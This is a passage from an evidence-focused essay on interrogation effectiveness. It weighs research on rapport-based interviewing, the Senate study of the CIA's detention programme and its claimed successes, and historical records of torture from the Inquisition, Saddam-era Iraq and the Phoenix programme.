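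How well interviewers apply the method seems to matter more. Dave Walsh and Ray Bull (2010) coded interviews with benefit fraud suspects, conducted by government investigators who were not police officers. Of the interviewers who showed acceptable skill, 63 per cent obtained a comprehensive account or a full confession, compared with 8 per cent of the rest. Skill probably explains only part of this gap, because a talkative suspect is easier to interview well, and Walsh and Bull thought that some suspects had decided to confess before they came in. However, in research cited by the High-Value Detainee Interrogation Group, about half of convicted offenders said they had been undecided about what to admit when the questioning began.

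The most ambitious work of this kind concerns terrorism. Alison, Alison and colleagues (2013), in *Why Tough Tactics Fail and Rapport Gets Results*, studied 58 British police interrogators. They had 418 audio and video recordings, 288 hours in all, of interviews with 29 suspects whom courts later convicted of terrorism-related offences. (Other accounts of the project give more than 600 or more than 1,000 hours, perhaps because the archive grew.)

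The team borrowed its idea of rapport from motivational interviewing, a style of counselling first developed for problem drinkers. CREST's *Building good rapport in interviews*, an article by the researchers, explains that the interviewer leaves the suspect free to choose whether to talk, accepts his account without judging it, adapts to where the conversation goes, draws out his beliefs and tries to understand his point of view. The interviewer can still be direct. In one example from the coding scheme, an interviewer reminds a suspect that he called Alex a very important person in his life, then asks why the two had not been in touch for nine months.

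Coders rated each interview for these skills and for good and bad behaviour on both sides. They also measured its "yield", the useful information it produced about the suspect's motive, opportunity and capability and about people, places, actions and times. Interviews that came closer to the counselling style had a higher yield, and suspects in them behaved more constructively. Demanding, sarcastic or patronising interviewers got less information. Bad interviewing reduced the yield more than good interviewing raised it, so avoiding bad behaviour may matter more in practice than being charming. A smaller analysis of 33 interrogations in Afghanistan and Iraq similarly found that when interrogators behaved badly, so did the people they questioned, and some refused to speak at all.

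These suspects faced long prison sentences, but the 418 recordings are not independent tests, because they cover 29 people and one stubborn man may appear in dozens of them. The team later extended its work to 804 tapes and 75 suspects, according to the University of Liverpool's *Compassionate approach to interrogation more effective, study shows*.

The main difficulty is that suspects also influence their questioners, because it is easy to be warm towards someone who is talking. A larger sample does not remove this problem. Suppose that half of 100 suspects are willing to talk and half are determined not to, and that officers treat 80 per cent of the willing ones warmly and 40 per cent of the determined ones. If warmth has no effect, and 70 per cent of the willing and 10 per cent of the determined give information however the officers behave, then 30 of the 60 suspects in warm interviews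 will talk, and 10 of the 40 in cold ones. Warmth would seem to double the rate, from 25 to 50 per cent.

In interrogations recorded in Los Angeles, detectives built rapport at the start and let it drop towards the middle, whether the interrogation ended in an admission or a denial. Rapport then rose again in the interrogations that ended in admissions and stayed low in those that ended in denials. The renewed rapport may have led to the admissions, or the detectives may have relaxed because the suspects had begun to give way. *Developing an Evidence-Based Perspective on Interrogation*, by Meissner, Surmon-Bohr and colleagues, reports a similar pattern in other criminal interrogations, where confrontation went with denials and rapport with cooperation. The cause could run either way there too, since a denial prompts an accusatorial officer to confront the suspect.

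The recordings also cannot show how well a method protects the innocent. All 29 of the original terrorism suspects were later convicted, so at best the study shows how guilty people respond, while diagnosticity also depends on how innocent people respond. In most other field studies, guilt is uncertain. Meissner and colleagues note that when researchers pooled such studies, accusatorial and information-gathering methods both produced more confessions than direct questioning. Only experiments showed a difference between the two methods in how many confessions were false.

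### What police and detainees report

In *Interviewing High Value Detainees*, Goodman-Delahunty, Martschuk and Dhami (2014) used interrogators' and detainees' accounts of real interrogations to compare four kinds of strategy, which they called legalistic, physical, cognitive and social. The social strategies included rapport, returning favours and fair treatment. Jarrett (2014) says the sample was 34 interrogators from several countries, including Australia, Indonesia and Norway, and 30 detainees, most of them held on suspicion of terrorism. He reports that the results again favoured rapport over coercion.

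According to the High-Value Detainee Interrogation Group, 85 per cent of the interrogators said they used social strategies, but only 25 per cent of the detainees said they had experienced them. The two groups were not describing the same interviews, and some detainees may have had reason to complain. Still, researchers who listened to 161 recorded suspect interviews heard officers build rapport at the start of only 3 per cent, which is good reason to doubt interrogators' accounts of their own conduct.

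That doubt also applies to the largest recent survey, in which Schell-Leugers and colleagues combined answers from 962 police officers in six countries. The Belgian officers were all Flemish, and the Spanish ones came from two national forces. All figures below are the officers' own reports and estimates.

| Force | Always record interviews | Suspects who confess | Own accuracy at telling truth from lies | Have met a false confession |
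|---|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | 31% | 57% | 70% | 45% |
| Belgium | 6% | 58% | 72% | 76% |
| Germany | 4% | 43% | 65% | 33% |
| Norway | 91% | 48% | 55% | 63% |
| Sweden | 12% | 44% | 66% | 40% |
| Spain, National Police | 1% | 36% | 81% | 83% |
| Spain, Civil Guard | 5% | 37% | 80% | 87% |

Fewer than 3 per cent of the officers said the main aim of an interview was to get a confession. Most described themselves as patient and respectful. On a scale from 1 (never) to 5 (always), they rated how often they confronted suspects with false evidence at 1.26 on average, and how often they used physical intimidation at 1.11. Schell-Leugers and colleagues conclude that European practice fits the information-gathering approach well.

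The answers are slightly less reassuring. The average rating was 2.98 for stressing the advantages of confessing and 2.95 for confronting suspects with the consequences of not cooperating, both almost exactly "sometimes". The first tactic is close to minimization and the second to maximization. On average, officers thought that 86 per cent of the suspects who stayed completely silent were guilty. Officers everywhere except Norway also thought they detected lies much more accurately than the 54 per cent people usually achieve from behaviour alone, although some may have been thinking of cases in which they had other evidence.

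Of the officers who had encountered false confessions and said what kind, 80 per cent reported only voluntary ones. That could be partly accurate, since many of the Scottish prisoners who reported making false confessions said they were protecting somebody. But an officer who has pressured an innocent person into confessing may not realise it, or may not want to admit it.

American officers estimated that about 66 per cent of suspects confess, compared with 46 per cent in the European survey. Schell-Leugers and colleagues suggest that gentler methods and easier access to lawyers may explain the gap. If so, nobody can tell from the surveys how many of the confessions that European officers did not get would have been true. More recordings would help, but more than half of the European officers said they did not record interviews with suspects.

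### The American review, and rapport as a tool

The United States came to this research through counter-terrorism. After the CIA's use of coercive methods, the Obama administration set up the High-Value Detainee Interrogation Group to question prisoners and gave it a research budget. Meissner and colleagues, who worked on the research programme, estimate that it spent more than $15 million on over 100 projects.

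The group's 2016 review concludes that non-coercive, rapport-based questioning is the most effective way to get accurate information. It recommends asking open questions, helping people remember, disclosing evidence late and recording the interview. Most of the findings behind it come from laboratories. A Defense Department rule forbids research on detainees, even by observation, so the evidence for military and intelligence interrogation comes largely from police work and experiments. Some of that evidence is weak. In one experiment, people revealed more about a mock plot in a spacious room with pictures of open windows and open water, but the reviewers admit that other researchers have challenged the reliability of such effects.

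The Reid company welcomed the programme. Reid's *High Value Detainee Group research validates the core principles* (2015) presents the programme's findings as confirmation that interrogators should treat every subject with understanding and empathy. Reid and the programme both recommend this, but the Reid technique combines it with an accusation.

The overlap is more uncomfortable in the review's list of ways to overcome resistance. One is to offer two alternatives that lead to essentially the same outcome, which sounds much like Reid's "alternative question". Another is to treat guilt as settled and the interrogation as the suspect's chance to explain himself. The reviewers warn that the second raises the risk of false confessions, but give no such warning about the first.

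Rapport can become a means of pressure. The review quotes an intelligence officer who defines rapport as winning a source's cooperation "without betraying indicators of manipulation or exploitation". Vallano and colleagues found in 2022 that rapport can also strengthen minimization. An excuse for the crime is more persuasive from someone the suspect has come to trust. PEACE avoids this problem only if the officer, after putting the suspect at ease, asks for an account and does not offer reasons why anyone might have done it.

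### Determined and trained detainees

The British recordings are the best evidence on whether kindness works on committed terrorists who have learned how to resist questioning. The suspects included Irish paramilitaries, who more often stayed silent or said "no comment", and men inspired by al-Qaeda, who more often took back what they had said. Interviews closer to the counselling style contained less of some kinds of resistance, such as one-word answers and claims to remember nothing, but more retractions, which the researchers had not expected. Suspects who talk more may have more to take back, but retractions are still a problem for an investigator who relied on the first version.

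However, the High-Value Detainee Interrogation Group cites an analysis of 27 videotaped Dutch police interviews in which the 15 Moroccan suspects tended to refuse information when officers were kind, and gave more when officers used threats that focused on their friends or family. This is a real exception, though a small one, and the extra information was not necessarily true. It also conflicts with a Dutch mock-crime experiment, in which friendliness and active listening worked best on students whose parents came from Morocco and other non-Western countries, while logical argument worked best on those with Dutch parents. Officers probably need to adapt to each person, but neither study shows that threats would be safe to use on people who might be innocent.

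None of this proves that rapport will work on any particular detainee. Some suspects told skilled interviewers nothing useful, and the British police could not try harsher methods on them for comparison. For the highest-value prisoners, the only evidence is individual cases. The most disputed is that of Abu Zubaydah, whom FBI agents questioned in 2002 before the CIA turned to harsher methods.

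## The CIA programme and the Senate report

Pakistani authorities working with the CIA captured Abu Zubaydah in March 2002, in a raid in which he was shot. The CIA flew him to a secret prison in another country, where Arabic-speaking FBI agents questioned him first. He told them who he was and said he wanted to cooperate. He was soon in hospital with a breathing tube because of his wounds, but he kept answering questions using an Arabic alphabet chart, while the agents helped care for him. On 10 April he picked out a photograph of Khalid Sheikh Mohammed, also known as "Mukhtar", and said he was the mastermind of the 11 September 2001 attacks.

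CIA officers believed he was holding back plans for new attacks. On 13 April, in an 11-minute meeting, one of them told him that he had "a most important secret" and left him to signal when he was ready to reveal it. He apparently went to sleep. After more weeks of questioning by both agencies, the CIA kept him in isolation for 47 days without questioning him. From 4 to 21 August, it interrogated him almost without a break. Its methods included waterboarding, which means pouring water over a bound prisoner's covered face so that he feels he is drowning. At one point he stopped responding, and bubbles rose through his open mouth.

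The CIA had told Justice Department lawyers that its team was certain Abu Zubaydah was withholding information about planned attacks. By late August the interrogators took his silence as proof that he had no such information, although in April they had taken it as a sign that he knew something. They recommended the same treatment as a template for later prisoners because it had settled whether he had the information.

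The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Committee Study of the Central Intelligence Agency's Detention and Interrogation Program* (2014) is the fullest public account of the CIA programme. The agency called its methods "enhanced interrogation techniques". Dianne Feinstein, who chaired the committee, wrote in the foreword that in her view they amounted to torture.

### Where the techniques came from

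Six days after the 11 September attacks, President George W. Bush authorised the CIA to detain people who posed a continuing, serious threat to Americans or were planning terrorism. His order did not mention interrogation. The agency's own rules banned force, and its experience supported the ban. In the 1960s it had imprisoned for three years Yuri Nosenko, a Soviet defector whom senior officers did not believe, and subjected him to sensory deprivation and forced standing. A former officer who later investigated the case called it "an abomination". In 1989 the agency told the Senate Intelligence Committee in writing that inhumane techniques "do not produce intelligence and will probably result in false answers".

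The Senate Intelligence Committee found no sign in the records that anyone at the CIA reviewed this history after September 2001 or consulted experienced interrogators. The agency relied on two psychologists, James Mitchell and Bruce Jessen, who appear in the committee's report under false names. Neither had worked as an interrogator or specialised in al-Qaeda. They had worked at the US Air Force's SERE (Survival, Evasion, Resistance and Escape) school, which puts selected troops through rough treatment to prepare them for capture by an enemy that ignores the Geneva Conventions. The CIA adapted its techniques from this training.

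The training drew on the Korean War, when Chinese and North Korean captors got American airmen to confess falsely to dropping germ bombs. Albert Biderman, a sociologist working for the Air Force, studied the returned prisoners and described their captors' methods in a 1957 article. The captors had relied less on beatings than on isolation, exhaustion, threats, humiliation, occasional favours and trivial orders that got prisoners used to obeying. They also made prisoners stand for hours, so that the pain seemed to come from their own bodies. In 2002 military trainers used a chart from Biderman's article to teach interrogators at Guantánamo Bay, the American military prison in Cuba.

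The captors in Korea wanted propaganda, so they did not care whether a confession was true. The survival school used the captors' methods only to teach resistance, and nobody had shown that these methods produced accurate information, although this does not prove that they cannot.

Mitchell expected the techniques to work by inducing "learned helplessness", a passive and depressed state that can follow bad events a person cannot control. He thought a prisoner in this state would be more likely to cooperate. The theory explains why a prisoner might stop resisting, but not why his answers would be true.

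### Six million pages and no interviews

In December 2007 the New York Times reported that the CIA had destroyed videotapes of the interrogations of two detainees, including Abu Zubaydah. The agency's director, Michael Hayden, assured the Senate Intelligence Committee that written cables described the sessions more than adequately. Committee staff who read the cables found that they described far more brutal treatment than Hayden had in his testimony, and in March 2009 the committee voted 14 to 1 for a full investigation.

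A small team then read CIA cables, emails, memoranda and chat logs. Calabresi (2014) in Time puts the total at 6.2 million pages, and Feinstein put it at 6.3 million. The White House withheld about 9,400 more documents. The full study runs to more than 6,700 pages and remains classified, but the committee published a summary of about 500 pages in December 2014.

The team interviewed nobody at the CIA. In August 2009 the Attorney General widened a criminal investigation into the treatment of detainees, and the agency then refused to make its staff talk to the committee. The Republicans withdrew from the work. In December 2012 the committee approved the study by 9 votes to 6, with one Republican joining the Democrats.

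The committee counted at least 119 detainees and concluded that at least 26 of them did not meet the legal standard for detention. The CIA used the enhanced techniques on at least 39, seven of whom gave no intelligence while in its custody. The true numbers may be higher, because the agency kept few records at the prison code-named COBALT, which housed more than half of the detainees.

Seven of the 39 detainees subjected to the techniques gave no intelligence, which means the other 32 gave some. The committee's findings do not include a matching figure for the 80 or so detainees who were not subjected to the techniques. Even with that figure, the comparison would not be fair, because the CIA tended to use the techniques on people it thought important.

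The 26 wrongful detentions are better evidence of the risks. The CIA put one man through ice-water baths and kept him standing without sleep for 66 hours before finding that he was probably not the person it wanted. It held another man, described as "intellectually challenged", only to put pressure on a relative, and used a recording of him crying to do so. The legal standard for detention concerned danger, not knowledge, so a man held wrongly might still have known something useful. But if the CIA could mistake a man's identity, it could also mistake what he knew, and interrogators often had no better evidence of a detainee's knowledge than an analyst's opinion.

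### Twenty claimed successes

The agency told the White House, Congress and the Justice Department that the techniques had produced "otherwise unavailable" intelligence that saved lives. The committee checked 20 of the examples the CIA cited most often against the agency's own records to see who had said what, and when.

On the day of publication, Harry Reid, the Democratic leader in the Senate, said of torture, "It has got us nothing, except a bad name" (*CIA Oversight Report*, 2014). Feinstein spoke next and was more careful, saying that the study does not claim that detainees gave no intelligence. It claims that each of the 20 examples failed for at least one of three reasons: the government already had other information that led to the success, the coerced detainee's information played no part in it, or the plot was not a real threat. She added that the committee never found a real "ticking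 bomb" case.

In the case of the "dirty bomb" plot and the arrest of José Padilla, the CIA later credited its enhanced techniques with information that Abu Zubaydah had given FBI agents on the evening of 20 April 2002, months before the agency began using the techniques that August. He told the agents that two men had come to him with a plan to set off a uranium-based device in the United States. He did not know their names and did not think the plan would work, but he described what they looked like. The agents had already confronted him with emails suggesting that he had sent the pair to Khalid Sheikh Mohammed. The head of the CIA's Abu Zubaydah task force said that his information "alone would never have allowed us to find them".

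During April the CIA usually kept Abu Zubaydah naked, played loud music or noise, and deprived him of sleep through nearly continuous questioning, in which FBI agents took part. According to a footnote in the study, he gave this information after being allowed to sleep. The records disprove the agency's claim about the August techniques, but they don't show that gentle questioning alone would have produced the same information.

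The committee's test was strict, because a coerced answer that usefully confirmed other intelligence still counted as a failure. The test was fair to the CIA, which had set the standard itself when it told government lawyers that the techniques were necessary. The agency had also chosen the examples, presumably from its best cases. The test shows that these claims of unique, life-saving intelligence were wrong, but it does not measure how often coerced answers in general were true.

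### A link between Iraq and al-Qaeda

The false answer with the gravest consequences came from Ibn al-Shaykh al-Libi, a Libyan who had run a training camp in Afghanistan. Pakistan detained him in late 2001, and in early 2002 the CIA transferred him to Egyptian custody for interrogation. He told his interrogators there that Iraq had trained al-Qaeda members to use chemical and biological weapons.

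The US Defense Intelligence Agency doubted him almost at once. In February 2002 its analysts noted that he did not say who had taken part or where, and thought he was probably misleading his questioners with stories he knew would keep their interest. President Bush nevertheless used the claim in a speech that October. Colin Powell, the Secretary of State, repeated it to the UN Security Council in February 2003, six weeks before the invasion of Iraq.

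Al-Libi withdrew the story after returning to CIA custody, and in early 2004 the agency recalled the reports based on it. The Senate Intelligence Committee published his explanation in 2006. He said that his interrogators had asked about links between al-Qaeda and Iraq, but he knew nothing about the subject and struggled to invent a story. They shut him in a box about 50 centimetres square for some 17 hours and then punched him for 15 minutes. He then told them that three al-Qaeda members had gone to Iraq to learn about nuclear weapons, using the names of real people to help him remember the details. The story pleased them, and they gave him food and a larger room.

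George Tenet, the CIA's director at the time, later wrote that al-Libi had clearly lied at some point, but that nobody knew when. This is strictly true, because a retraction can also be a lie. But American investigators searched Iraq after the invasion and found nothing to support the original claim, so the retraction is far more likely to be true.

The case closely fits the problem of uncheckable answers, because the interrogators supplied the subject, rewarded the answer they expected and had no way to test it. The Senate study largely does not cover the case, since its terms of reference excluded the treatment of prisoners in foreign custody.

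### Khalid Sheikh Mohammed's inventions

A single CIA source led the agency and the Pakistani authorities to Khalid Sheikh Mohammed in March 2003, according to *The Interrogation of Khalid Shayk Muhammad* (2014), a chapter of the Senate Intelligence Committee's study. He gave limited information in Pakistani custody. The CIA then took custody of him and immediately began using the enhanced techniques, waterboarding him at least 183 times. These sessions turned into a "series of near drownings", according to the CIA's internal records.

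The Flathead Beacon, a Montana newspaper, reported on one of Khalid Sheikh Mohammed's stories. He at first denied trying to recruit black Muslims in the United States, but after hours of interrogation that included waterboarding, he said he had sent a man to Montana to recruit African-American converts to Islam for attacks on petrol stations. As emptywheel's *KSM Had the CIA Believing in Black Muslim Convert Jihadist Arsonists* points out, Montana has only about 6,000 black residents and very few Muslims. The CIA took the story seriously for about three months, until he said he had made it up because he was under "enhanced measures".

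His other fabrications led the CIA to detain two brothers, Sayed Habib and Shaistah Habibullah Khan. He told these lies while interrogators were using the techniques on him, and they were the CIA's only grounds for linking the brothers to al-Qaeda. The case is a direct example of what Beccaria had warned about, that a man in pain will readily accuse others.

A false accusation could also lead to torture. In 2004 the CIA resumed the techniques and used them on Janat Gul, whom an informant had linked to a plot to disrupt the American election. Gul denied knowing of any plot. After interrogators deprived him of sleep, he had hallucinations described in the agency's records as "frightful". He had no way of proving his ignorance until the informant admitted that he had invented the story.

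The CIA still valued Khalid Sheikh Mohammed highly. Its internal assessment *Khalid Shaykh Muhammad*, which it released in 2020, calls him a premier source on al-Qaeda whose information shed light on the group's strategy, plots and key operatives. Yet even after the techniques had ended, the CIA continued to judge that he was withholding and inventing information. Both descriptions can be accurate, since a prisoner who talks for years may say much that is true and still lie about what matters most to him. Only outside evidence could separate his true statements from his false ones, because he made both under the same conditions.

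### The courier who led to bin Laden

American forces killed Osama bin Laden in Pakistan in May 2011, after the CIA traced a courier known as Abu Ahmed al-Kuwaiti to the house where both men lived. Former officials quickly credited the enhanced techniques, and the case remains the most contested of the 20.

By the end of 2002 the agency had a telephone number and an email address linked to the courier, a description of him, and reports that he was close to bin Laden. Some of this came from intercepted communications, and some from detainees held by other governments. The agency did not yet know his real name or where he was.

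The most useful detainee was Hassan Ghul, an al-Qaeda operative whom Kurdish forces captured in Iraq in January 2004. In his first two days with the CIA, before it used the enhanced techniques, he described Abu Ahmed as bin Laden's closest assistant and one of three people likely to be with him. He thought bin Laden was probably living in a house in Pakistan with few guards, and that Abu Ahmed carried his messages. One CIA officer recalled that Ghul "sang like a tweetie bird". The agency then moved him to another prison and kept him awake for 59 hours, until he hallucinated.

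The agency's defence rests on what detainees said after it had used the techniques on them. Ghul then said that Abu Ahmed had delivered a particular letter from bin Laden in late 2003, which the CIA considered firmer evidence than Ghul's earlier speculation. The agency also said that another detainee, Ammar al-Baluchi, had first identified Abu Ahmed as bin Laden's courier in 2003. The committee replied that al-Baluchi later took this back, and that Ghul had already given the essential information freely.

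Two more senior prisoners lied about Abu Ahmed. Khalid Sheikh Mohammed said that he had retired from al-Qaeda, and Abu Faraj al-Libi, whom Pakistan captured in 2005, denied knowing him and invented a different courier. CIA analysts took these lies as a sign that Abu Ahmed was important, and defenders of the programme count this as a benefit. But analysts could recognise the lies only because other people had already told them the truth. Without that information, the same answers would have led them away from Abu Ahmed.

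The records show that Ghul gave his main description before the techniques began, so the CIA did not need them to get it. The records do not show whether he would have added the detail about the letter if interrogators had kept talking to him without the techniques, because they tried that for only two days.

### What the CIA and the Republicans replied

The CIA sent the committee its comments on a draft of the study in June 2013 (CIA, 2013). Six Republican senators attached a longer rebuttal, *Minority Views* (Chambliss, Burr and colleagues, 2014), to the published version. The senators describe it as a critique rather than an independent investigation. Some of the disagreements are about facts that the records can largely settle.

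| Subject | Senate study | Reply | What the records show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of detainees | At least 119 | CIA: about 100, "not 10 and not 200" | The agency's own review in 2008 found at least 112 |
| People wrongly held | At least 26 | CIA: "far fewer", with no figure | The list uses the agency's own judgements about each person |
| Poor management | Lasted throughout | CIA: put right by early 2003 | In December 2003 officers reported holding detainees about whom they knew "very little" |
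| Abu Zubaydah's help in finding Ramzi bin al-Shibh, an al-Qaeda operative | No sign that he gave bin al-Shibh's whereabouts | Chambliss and colleagues: he placed him in Kandahar in late 2001 and gave enough to put him later in Karachi | The study's wording seems too absolute, but old locations do not show that he led anyone to the arrest in September 2002 |

The broader arguments are harder to settle. Defenders of the programme say interrogators used the worst treatment to bring a detainee to a "state of compliance", after which he would answer ordinary questions, and did not expect true answers during the treatment itself. If so, what he said in the following months matters more than lies he told on the waterboard. Fox News quotes the Republican senators as having "no doubt" that the detention programme saved lives. It also quotes a senior CIA operator who told them he missed the detainees'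 information every day.

Many detainees talked after interrogators used the techniques on them, but this is weak evidence that the techniques made them talk. Interrogators usually began the techniques as soon as a detainee arrived, so almost anything he said came afterwards, even if he would have talked anyway.

The few cases in which questioning came before the techniques give little support to the theory that the techniques made detainees cooperate. In April and May 2002 the CIA issued 95 intelligence reports based on what Abu Zubaydah said, and in August and September it issued 91. Ghul cooperated at once. Interrogators judged Ramzi bin al-Shibh cooperative too, but headquarters urged them to keep using the techniques. The CIA used them extensively on the last detainee, Muhammad Rahim, who gave no intelligence, and its own review of his case recommended more rapport-building. These are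 only a handful of cases, and reports vary in value, so they can't prove that the techniques never made anyone more cooperative.

The judgement that a detainee had become compliant was also unreliable. Mitchell and Jessen assessed detainees they were interrogating themselves, and their company received $81 million under a CIA contract that would have been worth more than $180 million if the agency had taken up every option. Reuters' *U.S. Senate report on CIA practices*, which reproduces the committee's findings, reports, however, that CIA staff repeatedly judged that the most effective method was to confront detainees with information the government already had.

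The Republicans' best procedural complaint is the lack of interviews. The Justice Department closed its criminal investigation in August 2012, more than three months before the committee voted and more than two years before it published, which left time to question at least some of the officers. The Republicans also reasonably objected that missing paperwork can't prove the study's claim that officers did no research into successful interrogation methods. Feinstein answered that records made at the time are better evidence than ten-year-old memories, and that her staff had used interviews the CIA's inspector general and oral history programme had already done with Tenet and many others.

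Which side is right depends on the question. Interviews would add little on whether Abu Zubaydah described the two men in April or August, because a dated cable is better evidence than memory. Interviews could have helped explain why officers thought a detainee had changed, or why they believed claims that turned out to be false. But the officers would have had strong reasons to defend themselves, so their answers would have needed checking against the cables.

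Chambliss and colleagues also accuse the committee of bias. They quote John Brennan, the CIA's director when it wrote its response, as calling the study a "prosecutor's brief". They show that the study was careless in places. An early version treated alleged abuses as established, although the inspector general had found the evidence disputed or unclear. The committee later corrected the wording. Such errors are a reason to read the study's general judgements with caution, but they do not change the dates in the cables.

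### Whether the same information was available without coercion

An early draft of the study said that interrogators had used the techniques on at least seven detainees almost immediately, so nobody could tell whether ordinary questioning would have produced the same information. The senators called this an "appeal to unknowable facts". After the study came out, Brennan similarly said that detainees who went through the techniques had given useful information, but that nobody could know whether the techniques were the cause.

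This objection is sound against anyone who says that rapport would certainly have worked on these detainees. It applies equally to the CIA, which had told the government that the information was "otherwise unavailable" and that people would die if the programme ended. If nobody can know what the detainees would have said without the techniques, the agency could not have known that it needed them. An outside reviewer it consulted in 2005 told it that "there is no objective way to answer the question of efficacy".

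In some of the 20 examples, the techniques were not needed to get the information, because the government already had it from another source or a detainee had given it before the techniques began. Whether they were needed is uncertain only for information that first appeared afterwards, such as Ghul's detail about the letter.

Publications since 2014 have not changed this picture much. The CIA's *Key Intelligence and Reporting Derived from Abu Zubaydah and Khalid Shaykh Muhammad*, a one-page list released in 2021, credits Abu Zubaydah with describing the two men with the dirty-bomb plan, which he did in April 2002. The Black Vault's *CIA Reprocesses Detention Program Record Under FOIA* reports that the agency released its 2013 response again in April 2025, but a version had been public since 2014. In 2018 Gina Haspel, who had run a secret CIA prison and was about to become the agency's director,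 told senators that the CIA should not have undertaken the programme. She also said that questioning al-Qaeda detainees had produced valuable information, and that it was not possible to know whether the techniques had played any part.

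## Other records of torture, and what extreme stress does to memory

The CIA usually began using its techniques soon after a detainee arrived, so its records seldom show what he would have said otherwise. The Spanish Inquisition, by contrast, which prosecuted heresy in Spain and its colonies for more than three centuries, often held and questioned prisoners for months or years before torturing them, and clerks wrote down what the prisoners said.

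### The Inquisition's archives

Ron Hassner, a political scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, has read hundreds of these handwritten records. In *The Cost of Torture* (2020), he concludes that the Inquisition tortured brutally and that the information it got was often reliable. His main evidence is that tortured witnesses' accounts of people, places, events and religious practices matched those of witnesses who had not been tortured.

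He used a manuscript covering 1,046 cases in Toledo between 1575 and 1610, and the trials of a secret Jewish community in Mexico City at the end of the sixteenth century. According to a summary of his article, *The Spanish Inquisition and the Effectiveness of Torture* (2020), the Toledo court tortured 123 people, and about 36 of them (29 per cent) confessed. Every confession agreed with the court's other evidence closely enough to bring a conviction.

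The court first collected testimony from others, sometimes for years. After an arrest, it told the suspect nothing about the charges and left him in a cell for days, weeks or months. The judges then told him only to tell the truth, and sent him back if he said nothing. If they decided on torture, usually with ropes or a form of waterboarding, they again tended to ask no questions, so he could not learn from questioning what the court wanted to hear.

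On 16 May 1596 Pedro Rodríguez Saz told the Mexico City court that the witnesses against him had lied. At the second turn of the cord around his arms, he begged to tell the truth. He named six people who had kept a Jewish fast with him at Manuel de Lucena's house, and he listed the fish, chickpeas, eggs and fruit he had eaten that night. Other members of the community could confirm or contradict such a detailed account.

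Lucena's aunt, Violante Rodríguez, refused to name anyone for nine months after her arrest in April 1595. After three turns of the rope, she incriminated five people, including her daughter. Because she had stayed silent for so long, it is very likely that torture made her talk. But three people had accused her before her arrest, and Hassner (2022), who compared the trials of twelve members of the community, found that torture only confirmed names that other witnesses had already given without torture.

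That finding may not hold for all the torture in Mexico City. *Corroborative Torture* (Hassner 2022) describes the eleven tortures in this second wave of trials as corroborative, unlike the earlier, exploratory ones.

The matching accounts are good evidence that torture can extract the truth from someone who knows it. They are weaker evidence that it separates the guilty from the innocent, because the court tortured people it already had reason to suspect. Suppose that 90 per cent of the people it tortured were guilty, and that guilty and innocent people were equally likely to confess. Nine out of ten confessions would be true, but they would have a diagnosticity of 1, meaning that a confession added no evidence of guilt. We also can't tell from the archive how many of the 87 people in Toledo who held out were innocent, rather than guilty but able to withstand the torture.

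The witnesses may not have been fully independent either. According to *The tortures of the Spanish Inquisition hold dark lessons for our time* (2023), Hassner's book describes systematic psychological torture as well as physical torture, so a witness who was never physically tortured may still have spoken under severe pressure. Priests also read out lists of forbidden customs in church, so everyone in Spain could learn what a secret Jew was supposed to do. Courts hunting witches in the same period tortured people until they confessed to impossible things, often in similar terms, so agreement between confessions is not enough to show that they are true. Pressure and common knowledge are still a better explanation for a general admission of fasting than for a guest list and a menu.

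### Why Hassner does not recommend it

Hassner thinks torture gave reliable results only under narrow conditions. The court had a large bureaucracy, years to work, many witnesses from the same community and no need for new leads. It also distrusted what people said under torture and checked it against other testimony. An interrogator looking for a bomb has none of these advantages. In the abstract of the 2020 article, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The Spanish Inquisition and the learning curve* (2020), he says nobody can expect reliable intelligence from "quick, amateurish, and half-hearted torture sessions".

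A modern state that tortured slowly and carefully, with enough testimony to check each answer, would have less need of the answers. Hassner urges "extreme caution" in applying his findings today, because the inquisitors had different aims and lived in a very different society. In an interview about his book *Anatomy of Torture*, he rejects claims that torture works better or worse than other methods, since nobody has run an experiment comparing them. He would prefer opponents of torture to argue that it is immoral.

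Historians interpret the Inquisition differently. Soyer (2017) argues that the Inquisition's use of torture in Spain and Portugal offers far more evidence that torture is counterproductive. The two views conflict less than they seem to, because a practice can produce true statements and still do its users more harm than good.

### Iraqi prisoners

The Inquisition's records come from the torturers, whereas *How Torture Fails* (Einolf, 2022) uses the testimony of 57 people tortured in Saddam Hussein's Iraq. It describes three ways torture failed. Some people who had worked against the regime refused to confess or give information. Innocent people gave false confessions and false information. Others who were guilty told the truth, but the torture continued and they then said untrue things.

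Most of the 57 said they had resisted and revealed nothing. They knew the regime relied on confessions to convict people and expected that talking would only bring more torture. Baliga and Ely's model predicts this silence when a prisoner can't trust the interrogator to stop. The people who told the truth and then lied faced the same problem, because a prisoner with nothing true left to tell can only meet the next demand by making something up.

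This sample has its own biases. It includes only people who lived to testify, so it omits anyone the regime executed after a true confession. Survivors may also be reluctant to admit that they betrayed their friends, which would make resistance look more common than it was. Victims do know whether they were guilty, which a torturer's clerk usually doesn't. Einolf's study is therefore good evidence that each kind of failure happens, but not of how often.

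### Rejali's survey

*Torture and Democracy*, by Darius Rejali, a political scientist at Reed College in Oregon, is much broader in scope. Rejali spent years tracing modern torture techniques, partly by reading the stories of resistance survivors and recording each technique by place and date. In a talk about the book, Rejali (2008) warned against trusting success stories. A veteran had told him about putting a knife to a German prisoner's throat and getting fairly good information about where the other soldiers were. Rejali replied that if the information had been bad, the veteran would be dead and couldn't have told the story.

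Rejali (2007), in *5 Myths About Torture*, also disputes the belief that everyone talks in the end. French prosecutors legally tortured 785 people between 1500 and 1750, and the share who said anything ranged from 3 per cent in Paris to 14 per cent in Toulouse. In Toledo, 71 per cent held out, and most people in Einolf's sample also stayed silent. These results are hard to reconcile with the simple decision model, in which almost everyone confesses once the pain is bad enough. Many of these prisoners probably expected a confession to bring death or further torture, and hoped that silence might save them. Rejali adds that studies of prisoners of war found personality to be the best predictor of who breaks, which fits Beccaria's view that torture sorts people by strength.

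Rejali thinks that a person who has information may lie no more often under torture than in ordinary questioning. The greater problem is that people who know nothing invent answers, which investigators then have to check. His main figures come from the Phoenix programme, an American effort in the Vietnam War to break up the Viet Cong's civilian network. He told his audience that digitised records showed 20 to 78 innocent people tortured for every guilty one. At those odds, even if guilty people were ten times as likely to confess as innocent people, someone who confessed would have only an 11 to 33 per cent chance of being guilty.

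But those odds mostly measure how badly the arrests were targeted. Gentle questioners would face the same odds with the same prisoners. Rejali also said that getting one accurate piece of information requires torturing thousands of innocent people, but that does not follow from a ratio of 20 to 78.

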